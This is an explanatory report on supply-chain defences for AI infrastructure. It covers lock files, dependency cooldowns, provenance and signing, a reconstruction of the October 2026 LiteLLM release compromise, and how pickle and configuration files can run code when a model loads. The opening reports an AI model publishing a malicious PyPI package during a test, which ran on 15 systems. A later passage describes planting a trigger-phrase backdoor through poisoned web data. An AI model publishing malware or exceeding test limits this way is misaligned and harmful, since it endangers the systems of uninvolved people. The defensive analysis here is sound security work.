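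Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security test and that the package ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The defences below work the same way whether a person or a model uploads the package.

### Locking dependencies to hashes

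An engineer who asks pip for `litellm` normally gets the newest version. With `litellm==1.82.6`, pip installs that version even if somebody has since published a malicious 1.82.8. This practice, called version pinning, would have protected a job that already used a clean version. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build used pinned versions.

Pinning only a package's version number leaves two weaknesses. LiteLLM needs other packages to run, and pip may install new versions of those unless the engineer pins them as well. A release can also contain several files, such as wheels for different operating systems, and until recently a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to an old, trusted version, and pip might have installed it instead of the existing files. PyPI now rejects new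 files for releases more than 14 days old. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, knows of no attack that used this method and thinks attackers hadn't noticed it.

A lock file removes both weaknesses. It lists the exact version of every package the program needs, including indirect dependencies, with the hashes of the permitted files. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash is not on the list. Several common tools can create a lock file, including uv, a newer alternative to pip. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many developers use for this purpose, records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lock file.

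Hashes don't show whether a package was safe when the engineer locked it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that the malicious LiteLLM versions were genuine PyPI uploads with valid hashes. Snyk found a public lock file containing the hash of the malicious Lightning version 2.6.3. Anyone who installed from that file while PyPI still offered that version would have received the malware, and the hash check would have passed.

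Locking therefore protects a team between updates, and the risk comes when somebody refreshes the lock file. For a team that does this once a month at a random time, the chance of hitting a 152-minute attack that month is about 0.35%, compared with 11% for the job that installs the newest version every day. Locking takes little work to set up, and it also lets engineers repeat an experiment with exactly the same software. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep the file up to date, because locking holds back security fixes as well as malware.

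The tools that build and test the software need to be pinned too. LiteLLM's official image had pinned dependencies, but the attackers probably got in through an unpinned scanner, Trivy, in its build system. For tools that run on GitHub Actions, PyPI recommends specifying the hash of the exact code instead of a tag. The attackers could move Trivy's tags to malicious code, but they couldn't make an existing hash refer to different code.

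### Private mirrors

Many companies run a private mirror, a server that stores copies of the packages their staff use. If the cluster installs everything from the mirror, its servers don't need to reach PyPI, and the company can decide in one place which versions to allow. This also prevents attacks like the torchtriton one, as long as the mirror never looks up the company's internal package names on PyPI.

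A mirror that copies each new version as soon as somebody requests it offers much less protection. It would have passed on the malicious LiteLLM within minutes. It could also have kept supplying the malicious copy after PyPI blocked the original, because removing a file from PyPI doesn't remove it from other servers. Snyk advised operators to block the malicious Lightning versions in their mirrors for this reason. Individual computers keep copies too, and PyTorch told people affected by torchtriton to clear pip's stored downloads.

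Running a mirror takes staff time, and researchers will complain if they have to wait for packages, so a small team may do better to start with lock files. For a company with a large cluster, the mirror is worth the effort because it can enforce rules that engineers might forget, such as a minimum age for new versions.

### Testing a three-day wait

A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore files uploaded less than a set time ago. With a three-day wait, an engineer who asks for the newest LiteLLM gets the newest version that is at least three days old. The installer uses the upload time PyPI recorded for each file, so an attacker can't make a new file look old. The wait also applies to indirect dependencies.

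uv already had this feature when PyPI published its incident report, and pip was adding it. PyPI suggests setting it for the whole computer, so that it applies every time somebody installs a package.

If people discover and remove a malicious version after time T, and an operator waits for time W, the operator is exposed for:

max(0, T − W)

A waiting period gives full protection if it lasts longer than it takes for the malicious release to be removed. The table below applies a three-day wait to the attacks covered here, the XZ Utils backdoor, and the Telnyx attack of 27 March 2026, in which the same malware campaign hit a package for phone and messaging services.

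| Attack | Time until removal or public discovery | Would a three-day wait have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | About 5 days | Only for the first three days |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | More than 12 hours | Very probably |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| PyTorch Lightning, 2026 | A matter of hours | Yes |

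A three-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks on PyPI packages, with almost no drawbacks. A seven-day wait would also have stopped the torchtriton attack, although people who install nightly builds want the latest changes and are unlikely to accept a wait of either length. The Handbook suggests seven days for company mirrors. That seems better than three for a training cluster, because a long training run keeps the same packages from start to finish.

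No practical waiting period would have dealt reliably with XZ Utils, because an operator would have had to wait about five weeks. The table may still make waiting look better than it is, because it includes only discovered attacks. Malware that goes unnoticed for a year would have outlasted any of these waiting periods. The recent attackers were also in a hurry. The LiteLLM malware used so much of McMahon's processor and memory that his computer almost stopped working, which is how he found it. A more patient attacker could write malware that stays inactive for a week after installation, so early users notice nothing.

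### Late fixes and the first people to install

Waiting also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a library, an operator with a seven-day wait remains vulnerable for a week longer than necessary. PyPI acknowledges this problem and recommends combining the wait with a tool that checks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, ignore the waiting period for security fixes by default. An engineer can also override the wait manually for a particular package.

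Exempting urgent fixes from the waiting period gives attackers an opening. Ultralytics 8.3.42 was supposed to fix the malware in 8.3.41, but anyone who skipped the wait to install it got the same malware. Operators should make exceptions for one version at a time, and only after someone has reviewed the changes. Returning to an older clean version is often safer than installing a new one. During the Lightning attack, for example, Lightning AI told users to go back to version 2.6.1.

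Critics also argue that waiting works only because other people don't wait. If everyone waited three days to install a new version, a malicious one would go unnoticed and everyone would install it on the fourth day. The LiteLLM attack gives this argument some support, since McMahon discovered the malware by accidentally running it and PyPI received 13 reports from worried users.

But security companies also scan new PyPI packages automatically, before anyone has to install them. Snyk says that automated scanners flagged the malicious Lightning versions about 18 minutes after publication. In the Telnyx attack, PyPI automatically quarantined the package after reports from researchers it trusts. This took longer than the LiteLLM quarantine, but even a response time of several hours is well within a three-day wait.

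Scanners are less likely to catch carefully hidden code like the XZ backdoor, which somebody found only by running it. For that kind of attack, the critics are partly right that widespread waiting could slow discovery, but it is unlikely to prevent discovery because many people will always want the newest version immediately. A large AI company can also do some of the early testing itself by installing new versions right away on an isolated machine with no real credentials or data, and watching what they do during the cluster's waiting period.

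Waiting is also a particular problem in AI work because support for a new GPU or newly released model often arrives in a library update, and researchers may need it the same day. They can usually test the update on a separate machine first. If the cluster itself needs it at once, the operator can allow that single version and keep the waiting period for all other packages, including any new dependencies the update adds.

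## Signatures and build provenance

A waiting period works because somebody else finds the malware first, but an installer could refuse some malicious releases immediately by checking where their files came from. A hash can show whether a file has changed, and a signature can show who approved it. To learn how the file was built, the installer needs build provenance, a signed record of the source code, build system and steps that produced it.

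In March 2026, attackers used the LiteLLM project's own token to upload two malicious versions, both with valid hashes. But the project's build system had not built them from its source code, so an installer that required valid provenance would have rejected them. In October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's build system, which made provenance a much weaker defence.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a team keeps a Python library called `gridload` on GitHub, at `example/gridload`, and wants to publish version 2.4. A maintainer starts the release workflow, a script that GitHub runs on a temporary virtual machine.

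The workflow needs permission to upload the package to PyPI. Many projects store a PyPI token for this, which stays valid until someone revokes it. With trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, the team instead tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish `gridload`. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names both. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the ones the team registered. If both checks pass, PyPI returns an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes, so someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it.

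The build service also writes a record of what it did. The usual format is in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the files by hash, and a predicate, which holds the claims about them. For `gridload`, the main contents would be:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | The name and SHA-256 hash of the finished package |
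| Source | `example/gridload`, and the hash of the exact version of the code |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service |
| Parameters | The release workflow and the settings the maintainer chose |
| Dependencies | Tools and libraries that the build downloaded, if the builder records them |

The workflow then signs the record through Sigstore, a free public signing service. In Sigstore's method, called keyless signing, the workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with its GitHub identity token. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow. The workflow signs the record and discards the private key, so the team has no signing key to protect afterwards.

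A user who installs `gridload` a month later needs evidence that the workflow signed the record before the certificate expired. Sigstore therefore enters each signature in a public log. The log's operator combines the hashes of the entries in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, whose hashes are e₁ to e₄, the calculation is:

root = H(H(e₁ ‖ e₂) ‖ H(e₃ ‖ e₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies e₄ and H(e₁ ‖ e₂). The user combines these with e₃ and checks that the result matches the root the operator signed. A proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier root could notice. The `gridload` team can also search the log for signatures in its name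 that it doesn't recognise.

Finally, the user's software hashes the package, compares the result with the subject, and checks the signature, certificate and log entry. It must also compare the source, builder and workflow with the ones the user expects. This comparison is easy to leave out, but the other checks offer little protection without it, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own repository. An attacker could build a malicious package from `examp1e/gridload`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and produce a valid record of the build.

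### What the SLSA levels protect against

Google proposed the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now maintains it. SLSA's build levels rank packages by how hard it would be to forge their provenance.

| Build level | What it requires | What a user can detect by checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
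| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A package that somebody altered after the build, or built elsewhere |
| 3 | Also, builds that can't affect one another, and signing keys that build scripts can't reach | Forged records from inside a build; the isolation itself prevents tampering between builds |

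Level 2 would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM if users had refused packages without provenance. It would also have stopped the last two malicious Ultralytics versions of 2024, which the attacker uploaded directly. It would not have stopped the first two, which the project's real build process produced using a contaminated cache. Level 3 requires the build service to prevent one build from contaminating another's cache.

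The XZ Utils backdoor is a harder case. If Linux distributors had accepted only archives that a hosted service built from the public repository, the attacker would have had to put the line that activated the backdoor in that repository too, where somebody might have read it. But the attacker was a maintainer who could approve changes, and no build level protects against malicious source code that an authorised person has approved.

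Users also have to trust the build service. An intruder inside GitHub's systems could sign false records for many projects at once, and those records would still appear to meet the requirements.

### Attestations on PyPI

Since November 2024, PyPI has accepted signed statements about packages, which it calls digital attestations. They use the in-toto format and Sigstore's keyless signing. PyPI's standard upload tool for GitHub creates them automatically for projects that use trusted publishing. PyPI checks that each attestation matches its file and that the signer is one of the project's registered publishers before publishing it with the file.

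PyPI's default attestation links a file's hash to the workflow that published it. It doesn't list the build's source or steps, though PyPI also accepts full SLSA provenance. The omission matters little when a project builds and publishes from the repository that holds its code, because the workflow's name reveals the source. When a project publishes from a separate repository, the default attestation identifies that repository but doesn't show where the code came from.

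At the end of 2025, only a minority of the files uploaded to PyPI came with an attestation. An operator who required one for every package on a training cluster would therefore be unable to install much of the software it needs. The share of users who verify attestations is probably much smaller, but it is harder to measure because they do it on their own machines. Pip's hash check doesn't verify attestations, so an engineer normally has to run a separate tool.

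An operator can still use the attestations that exist. A private mirror could record which workflow published each package, and hold back a new version if its attestation is missing or names a different workflow. Some of these holds would be false alarms, because projects move or reorganise their releases, but each would give staff a specific change to ask about.

### How attackers published LiteLLM 1.107.0

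On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to the project's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account of how this happened and replaces several updates from the first two days, some of which were wrong.

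The incident began on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The team quickly noticed, removed the file from view and identified the exposed keys that needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled the master key.

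The agents needed access to GitHub to propose their changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a login token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation, instead of creating an account with limited rights. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attackers used the master key to enter the platform and copy this token, which gave them full control of every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor login didn't stop them, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the second check and doesn't repeat that check before sensitive changes.

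The attackers then added workflows to internal repositories. When LiteLLM's build system ran these workflows, they sent out the secrets stored there, including login tokens for two engineers with maintainer access to the project. Jensen and Wang report that the attackers then had access to three people's accounts and could use one to propose a change and another to approve it.

The attackers next targeted the repository that controls releases. They proposed a change that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository, but strict approval rules stopped them from merging it. They then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change.

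A LiteLLM release normally needs one authorised engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that, according to LiteLLM's early updates, the attackers also used an engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

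The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, under the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. LiteLLM's staff learned of the attack only shortly before 13:00. Jensen and Wang say that removing the images took longer because they had to wake the people with access to the image registry. A company that publishes widely used software should always have somebody awake or on call who can withdraw it.

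The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) relays a figure from Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week, or 2,280 a minute. The malicious version's share of installations was therefore roughly:

49,000 ÷ 104 minutes ≈ 470 a minute

470 ÷ 2,280 ≈ 21%

The same calculation gave 46% for the March attack, which also happened on a weekday at a similar hour. More users may have pinned their versions or adopted waiting periods since then. But the two download counts come from different organisations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

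Like the second malicious version in March, this one ran whenever Python started. It searched for cloud credentials, login keys and the credential files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, according to Help Net Security. Replacing the keys the next day would probably have been too late to prevent that first use.

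### Why the March hardening failed

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its tests into isolated environments and put its release process in a separate repository. LiteLLM says it also adopted trusted publishing, signed its container images, and prevented anyone from changing the tag of a published release. These changes would have blocked a repeat of the March attack, which relied on a permanent PyPI token.

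But the October attackers didn't need a PyPI token, because they controlled LiteLLM's release workflow, and trusted publishing lets PyPI accept uploads from that workflow. The company had removed one long-lived credential from its release process, but a more powerful one, the owner's GitHub token, was stored in an experimental tool outside that process.

Separating the repositories failed for the same reason, since the owner's token worked on both. The fixed tags protected version 1.106.2 and earlier releases from tampering, but 1.107.0 was a new release with a new tag. Tags such as `latest` have to move with every release, so anyone who used them got the malicious image.

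Relaxing the approval rule was a smaller mistake than letting one GitHub account override every control on releases and then giving a copy of its token to an experimental tool. Restoring the rule would have made the attack harder to hide, but Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it anyway. They believe that the attackers used separate accounts mainly to avoid suspicious entries in the audit log.

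### The missing hyphen

Build records for the container image listed the attackers' repository, `Berri-AI/litellm`, as the source, according to Help Net Security. The real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the hyphen.

A strict source check would therefore have rejected the container image. The check would have had to run before the image started and compare the whole name with one the user had stored beforehand, since a person reading the record could easily miss the hyphen. Checking only LiteLLM's signature would not have helped, because IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the manipulated packages as signed.

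It is less clear that a source check would have stopped the Python package. The reports describe a record for the container image, not for the package files on PyPI. If those files had only PyPI's default attestation, it would have named LiteLLM's genuine release workflow, and a publisher check would have passed. Users would then have needed full provenance, including a record of where the release workflow got its code, to reject the files.

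The reports also don't establish that the container's build record was signed. This made no difference in October, because the attackers left the false name in place. If many users had been checking the name, the attackers could have written the correct one in an unsigned record. They could not have changed the name from inside the build if a level 3 build service had signed the record.

The attackers could still have put their malware in the real repository, since the owner's token let them change that as well. The provenance record would then have correctly named `BerriAI/litellm` as the source. But many people watch that repository, and the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, according to IT-Administrator. A source check would not have guaranteed safety, but it would have forced the attackers to choose between a rejected release and a much more visible one.

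### What keyless signing changes

Until October, LiteLLM signed all its container images with a single stored key, so a valid signature showed only that someone with access to that key had signed the image. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October, a reasonable precaution after intruders had been inside its build system for 11 days. Otherwise, anyone who had copied the old key could have kept signing malicious images on their own computer.

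Users then had to decide whether to trust the new key, which came from the same GitHub organisation that the attackers had just controlled. On 30 October, a week after the replacement, LiteLLM announced that GitHub was displaying the change of key as verified, and published the new key's fingerprint, a short hash that identifies it, on its blog.

On 15 November the company said it had moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This leaves no stored key to steal or replace. If LiteLLM uses Sigstore's public log, outsiders can see each signature it makes. Users can also check the specific workflow named in the certificate.

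Keyless signing would not have prevented the October attack. The attackers ran LiteLLM's real release workflow, so Sigstore would have issued the workflow a genuine certificate, and the malicious image would have had a valid keyless signature. An operator who verifies LiteLLM's new signatures should also check the source the image was built from, if LiteLLM publishes a signed record of it.

### Provenance in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

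The malicious `mistralai` package of May 2026 was part of a campaign that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM's account of the campaign doesn't establish whether any of the malicious packages carried valid provenance.

Whether a malicious package has a valid provenance record depends on how the attackers published it. If they stole a token and uploaded a file from their own computer, they could not have produced a valid record from the project's build service. If they ran code inside the project's release workflow, as the October attackers could at LiteLLM, they could have obtained a valid record automatically. An investigator with a copy of the package can check its hash against the registry's attestations and Sigstore's log. The result applies only to that package, because one campaign can use both methods on different projects.

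Operators should assume that malware can have valid provenance. Provenance still helps investigators after an attack, because it identifies the workflow that published the malware. If a project normally publishes provenance, a malicious version without it suggests that the attacker used a stolen token rather than the project's workflow.

### Rebuilding a release elsewhere

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Someone outside the project can then check a release by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, without trusting the project's build service.

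An outsider could have exposed the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 by rebuilding the package from the official source code. That code was clean, so the rebuilt file would not have contained the malware and its hash would not have matched that of the published package, whatever the attackers had written in the build record. The same method would have shown that something was wrong with the XZ Utils release archives, if those archives had been reproducible.

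Most builds need some work before an outsider can reproduce them exactly. A package may contain the build time or the name of a folder on the builder's computer, and either changes the hash. Different compiler versions can also produce different machine code from the same source. The malicious LiteLLM release came in seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, so an outsider would have had to reproduce the one their own systems used. Large GPU libraries are even harder to reproduce, because compiling them can take hours on a powerful machine.

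Until a project's builds are reproducible, a mismatch between a rebuilt package and the published one proves very little, because someone still has to find out whether malware or a timestamp caused it. Rebuilding therefore makes most sense for a few packages that run on every server, and an operator can do it during the waiting period. Rebuilding does not protect against malicious source code, since every honest rebuild will contain the same malware.

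### Approval that one account can't override

LiteLLM's two-person rule failed because one intruder could act as two people. The two approvals need to come from credentials that one break-in is unlikely to expose together, and no single account should be able to turn off the requirement.

Suppose that three maintainers each keep a signing key on a separate hardware device, and users accept a release only if two of the three have signed it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is:

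3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how much the protection depends on the approvals being independent. If all three maintainers approve releases through GitHub accounts, and an organisation owner can change the approval rules, an attacker who steals the owner's token needs no other credentials to publish a malicious release. The chance of a malicious release is then at least 5% again, however many approvals the rules require.

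The attacker controls the project's own GitHub settings, so the users' software or the package registry has to enforce the approval requirement. Approvers also need to see what they are approving, because a maintainer shown only "release 1.107.0" can't tell malware from a clean version. Approval provides much more assurance if the screen shows the hash of a package that a second system has independently rebuilt.

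All this slows releases down. LiteLLM relaxed its rule because it wanted to ship fixes more often, and other busy projects will face the same pressure. On 2 November, the company announced changes to how often it releases new versions and a trial of a version with long-term support (LiteLLM, 2026). Fewer releases would make a strict approval process easier to keep.

### Signing a model

A large model is usually a folder of files, with the weights split into dozens of parts alongside configuration files and sometimes program code. OpenSSF's model-signing format, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, covers the whole folder with one signature. The signing software hashes each file and writes a list of the names and hashes. It also combines the hashes into one value for the entire model:

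d = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the hashes of the individual files. The software puts the list in an in-toto statement and signs it, either through Sigstore or with a key the publisher already has. A user hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the signed list.

Signing the list of file names and hashes lets a user detect added files, removed files and swapped file names, as well as altered weights. For example, if an attacker adds a Python file to a folder of genuine weights, the check fails because the new file is not on the list, even though the original files still have the right hashes. The user must still check that the signer is the expected publisher, as with a software package.

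NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since 2025. On hubs where anyone can upload a model, such as Hugging Face, publisher signatures are still unusual. A user can record an unsigned model's hashes, but these reveal only changes made after that. A cluster operator can also sign its own checkpoints. This would stop a job from loading a checkpoint that an attacker has altered in shared storage, as long as the attacker can't also reach the signing system.

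### What a signature on weights leaves out

Suppose a company trains a model on text from the public web, where somebody has planted pages that make the model give a harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The company then hashes and signs the weights. The signature is valid and the weights are exactly the ones the company made, but they contain the planted behaviour.

A signature on a model file covers only the weights that training produced. In general, nobody can recover the training data from the weights or use them to confirm that the model's developer used a particular dataset. Repeating the training run doesn't confirm it either, because large runs, unlike reproducible software builds, rarely give the same result twice.

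A publisher can add a provenance record listing the hashes of the datasets, the training code and the starting model. If the training platform creates and signs this record itself, the publisher can't easily claim to have used different data. Hardware attestation could add evidence about the machines used for training. A buyer who has the datasets could then search them for planted text. But most publishers don't release their training data, and a hash doesn't help an outsider judge what a secret dataset contains.

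### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. Once somebody reported that LiteLLM 1.107.0 was malicious, an operator with an accurate list for every container image could have searched for that version and found the affected images in minutes. The operator could not have used the list to tell that the version was malicious before the report.

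SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for an AI model's type, training datasets, training settings, test results and known limitations. A dataset can have its own entry describing where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. An operator can also record which starting model each of its own models came from, and so find every model affected by a problem in a starting model.

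The supplier usually fills in these fields, and the formats don't require anyone to check them. A signature on the document proves that the supplier made the claims, but not that they are true. Entries an operator can verify, such as file hashes and package versions, are the most dependable. Claims about training data are much harder to test, so a buyer seriously concerned about a model's origin should ask for the records behind them.

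## How loading a model file can run code

A trained model's weights are numbers, and software needs to know how to arrange them before it can use the model. Some file formats describe the arrangement as plain data, such as a list of layers and their sizes. Others contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer follows when it loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can also make the computer run malicious code.

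Files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, contain instructions of this sort. The format is convenient because it can save almost any Python object, including a whole model with its settings. PyTorch made it the official format for its models in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), and much of the industry followed. The danger was already well known. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about untrusted pickles back to 2011.

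### The pickle machine, step by step

Python reads a pickle with a small interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine works through the file one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the end. Suppose somebody has saved the fraction 3/4. Apart from a short header, the file could contain these six instructions:

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
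|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports `Fraction` from Python's `fractions` module | `Fraction` |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 3 | `Fraction`, 3 |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 4 | `Fraction`, 3, 4 |
| TUPLE2 | Joins the last two items into a pair | `Fraction`, (3, 4) |
| REDUCE | Calls `Fraction` with 3 and 4, and keeps the result | 3/4 |
| STOP | Returns the last item to the program | Empty |

The file holds the numbers 3 and 4 and the name `Fraction`, but none of the code for handling fractions. Python finds that code on the computer loading the file. A saved model works in much the same way, except that the function it names rebuilds a block of weights.

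The name gets into the file when somebody saves the object. Python calls the object's `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments, and writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle. For a class that holds weights, the function would normally be one that rebuilds them. An attacker can write a class whose method returns a function for running system commands, and Python will save that function's name just as it saved `Fraction`. The victim doesn't need a copy of the attacker's class, because loading the file uses only the function and its arguments.

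The pickle machine doesn't check whether a function has anything to do with models, so it can call functions in Python's standard library that start other programs, delete files or open network connections. These functions run with the privileges of the program loading the file. The machine calls them at the REDUCE step, before loading has finished, so the rest of the file can still rebuild a genuine model. The user then gets a working model and may notice nothing wrong.

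An attacker can also use the import step, since importing a Python module runs the code in it. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes attacks in which the pickle imports a module that the attacker has uploaded to PyPI or packaged with the model.

Other instructions change objects that already exist, including some that aren't part of the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Python's extension registry, a table that lets a pickle refer to a function by number. In its example, the pickle changes the table so that a number leads to a function for running system commands, then uses that number. The pickle never imports the function by name, so a search of the file's import instructions would not find it.

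Loading the file is enough for any of these attacks to work, unless the library restricts what a pickle can do. PyTorch now uses a restricted loader by default, and NumPy, a library for numerical work, reads pickled data only if the user sets `allow_pickle=True`.

Users can't always tell from a file's name whether it contains a pickle. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways of reaching Python's pickle loader through five common libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. Some of these involve unpacking an archive or decompressing a file first. Conversely, Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had suspicious extensions but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and found that 580 didn't need pickle.

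### Python code shipped with the weights

A new kind of model may need new code as well as new weights. For example, a research group might invent a way of tracking word order that no existing library supports. The group can publish the Python code in the same repository as the weights so that others don't have to write it. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%). Nearly two-thirds of those 36,697 were for generating text. On two much smaller sites, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository relied on custom code.

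Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads the Python files and imports them into the user's program. The format of the weights makes no difference, because the malicious code would be in a separate Python file. The setting gives users a clear choice, but they have a strong reason to enable it, since a model that needs its own code won't load otherwise.

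Approving one repository can also lead to running code from others. Siddiq and colleagues used several tools to check the Python files that could run when a user loads a model. One tool, Semgrep, found possible security problems in 1,691 Hugging Face repositories, most often code that loads pickles or similar data that may be unsafe. Another, Bandit, reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face. These findings are evidence of careless programming, not of attacks, but they mean that a user who reads only the first repository's code may miss part of what will run.

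The owner of a repository can also change the code after a user has reviewed it. Users can avoid loading the changed code by specifying the hash of the revision they reviewed, as projects can do for the tools they run on GitHub Actions.

### Layers, configuration files and parsers

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers turn a Python function into a model layer, called a Lambda layer. When they save the model, Keras can store the function's compiled code in the file, whereas pickle normally stores only a function's name. The code can run when Keras rebuilds the model or passes data through the layer. Recent versions have a safe mode, on by default, that is meant to refuse such layers, so the user normally has to turn it off for the code to run.

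TensorFlow's SavedModel format describes a model as a series of built-in operations. Most do arithmetic, but some read files, write files or communicate over a network. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four attacks that other researchers had built from these operations. One read the user's SSH key and sent it to another machine. Another tampered with the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer. For the attacks to work, the user had to run the model as well as load it, but did not have to change any settings. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel in this way.

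Configuration files can also cause code to run. Some libraries build a model by reading the name of a Python function or class, and its arguments, from a configuration file. Hydra, a widely used configuration tool, reads the name from an entry called `_target_`. A harmless entry might name PyTorch's `Linear` class and give it 512 inputs and 10 outputs, which would create one layer of a network. If the library accepts any name, an attacker can substitute a function that runs system commands, much as with pickle. The commands run when the user loads the model through that library, even if the user never opens the configuration file.

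A configuration file can also direct a library to a pickle that the user didn't choose. Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the user called an ordinary loading function and the library automatically loaded a malicious pickle listed in the project's configuration.

Even a format that holds only data needs a parser, the code that reads the file, and the parser may have flaws. Suppose that a file states how many entries it contains, n, and a parser sets aside 16 bytes of memory for each. Many programs store sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If the file gives n as 2⁶⁰ + 1, the parser calculates:

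16 × (2⁶⁰ + 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 16, which becomes 16

The parser therefore sets aside enough memory for one entry. When it copies in the second, it overwrites whatever the program stored in the next part of memory. An attacker who controls the file's contents can sometimes use such a mistake to run code. The user only has to open the file with a vulnerable version of the parser, and gets no warning. This attack is harder than writing a malicious pickle because the attacker has to find a flaw first, and it stops working once the user installs a fix. The pickle format lets files call functions by design, so no ordinary patch removes the danger.

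### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025 there were 16,661 of them, and 44.9% contained pickle files. Repositories that held models only in pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors, a format that holds only data, had another 1.7 billion downloads a month. These figures count downloads of the whole repository, so they don't show which version people loaded. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, and a user with older software may still load it.

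Pickle is much less common in newer models. Qin and colleagues found it in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, using a similar minimum number of downloads. People who publish new models have probably mostly moved to other formats, while many older pickle models remain in use. The 44.9% found by Kellas and colleagues covers popular repositories of any age, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a fall in pickle use over about a year. Some new pickle files are also very popular. The most popular one that Qin and colleagues found, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

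An AI company that starts only from recent large language models may therefore be able to avoid pickle, but one that also uses older models, for example to label images or transcribe speech, will probably still come across it.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Several research teams have searched Hugging Face for malicious models. Ali and Case ran each model in an isolated environment and recorded which files it opened, which programs it started and which connections it made. The table compares their results with those of two earlier detection systems, MalHug and ModelTracer.

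| Search | Models scanned | Malicious models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | 705,000 to 760,000, depending on the source | 91 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 | About 1 in 900 |
| Ali and Case, uploads of March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | About 1 in 2,600 |
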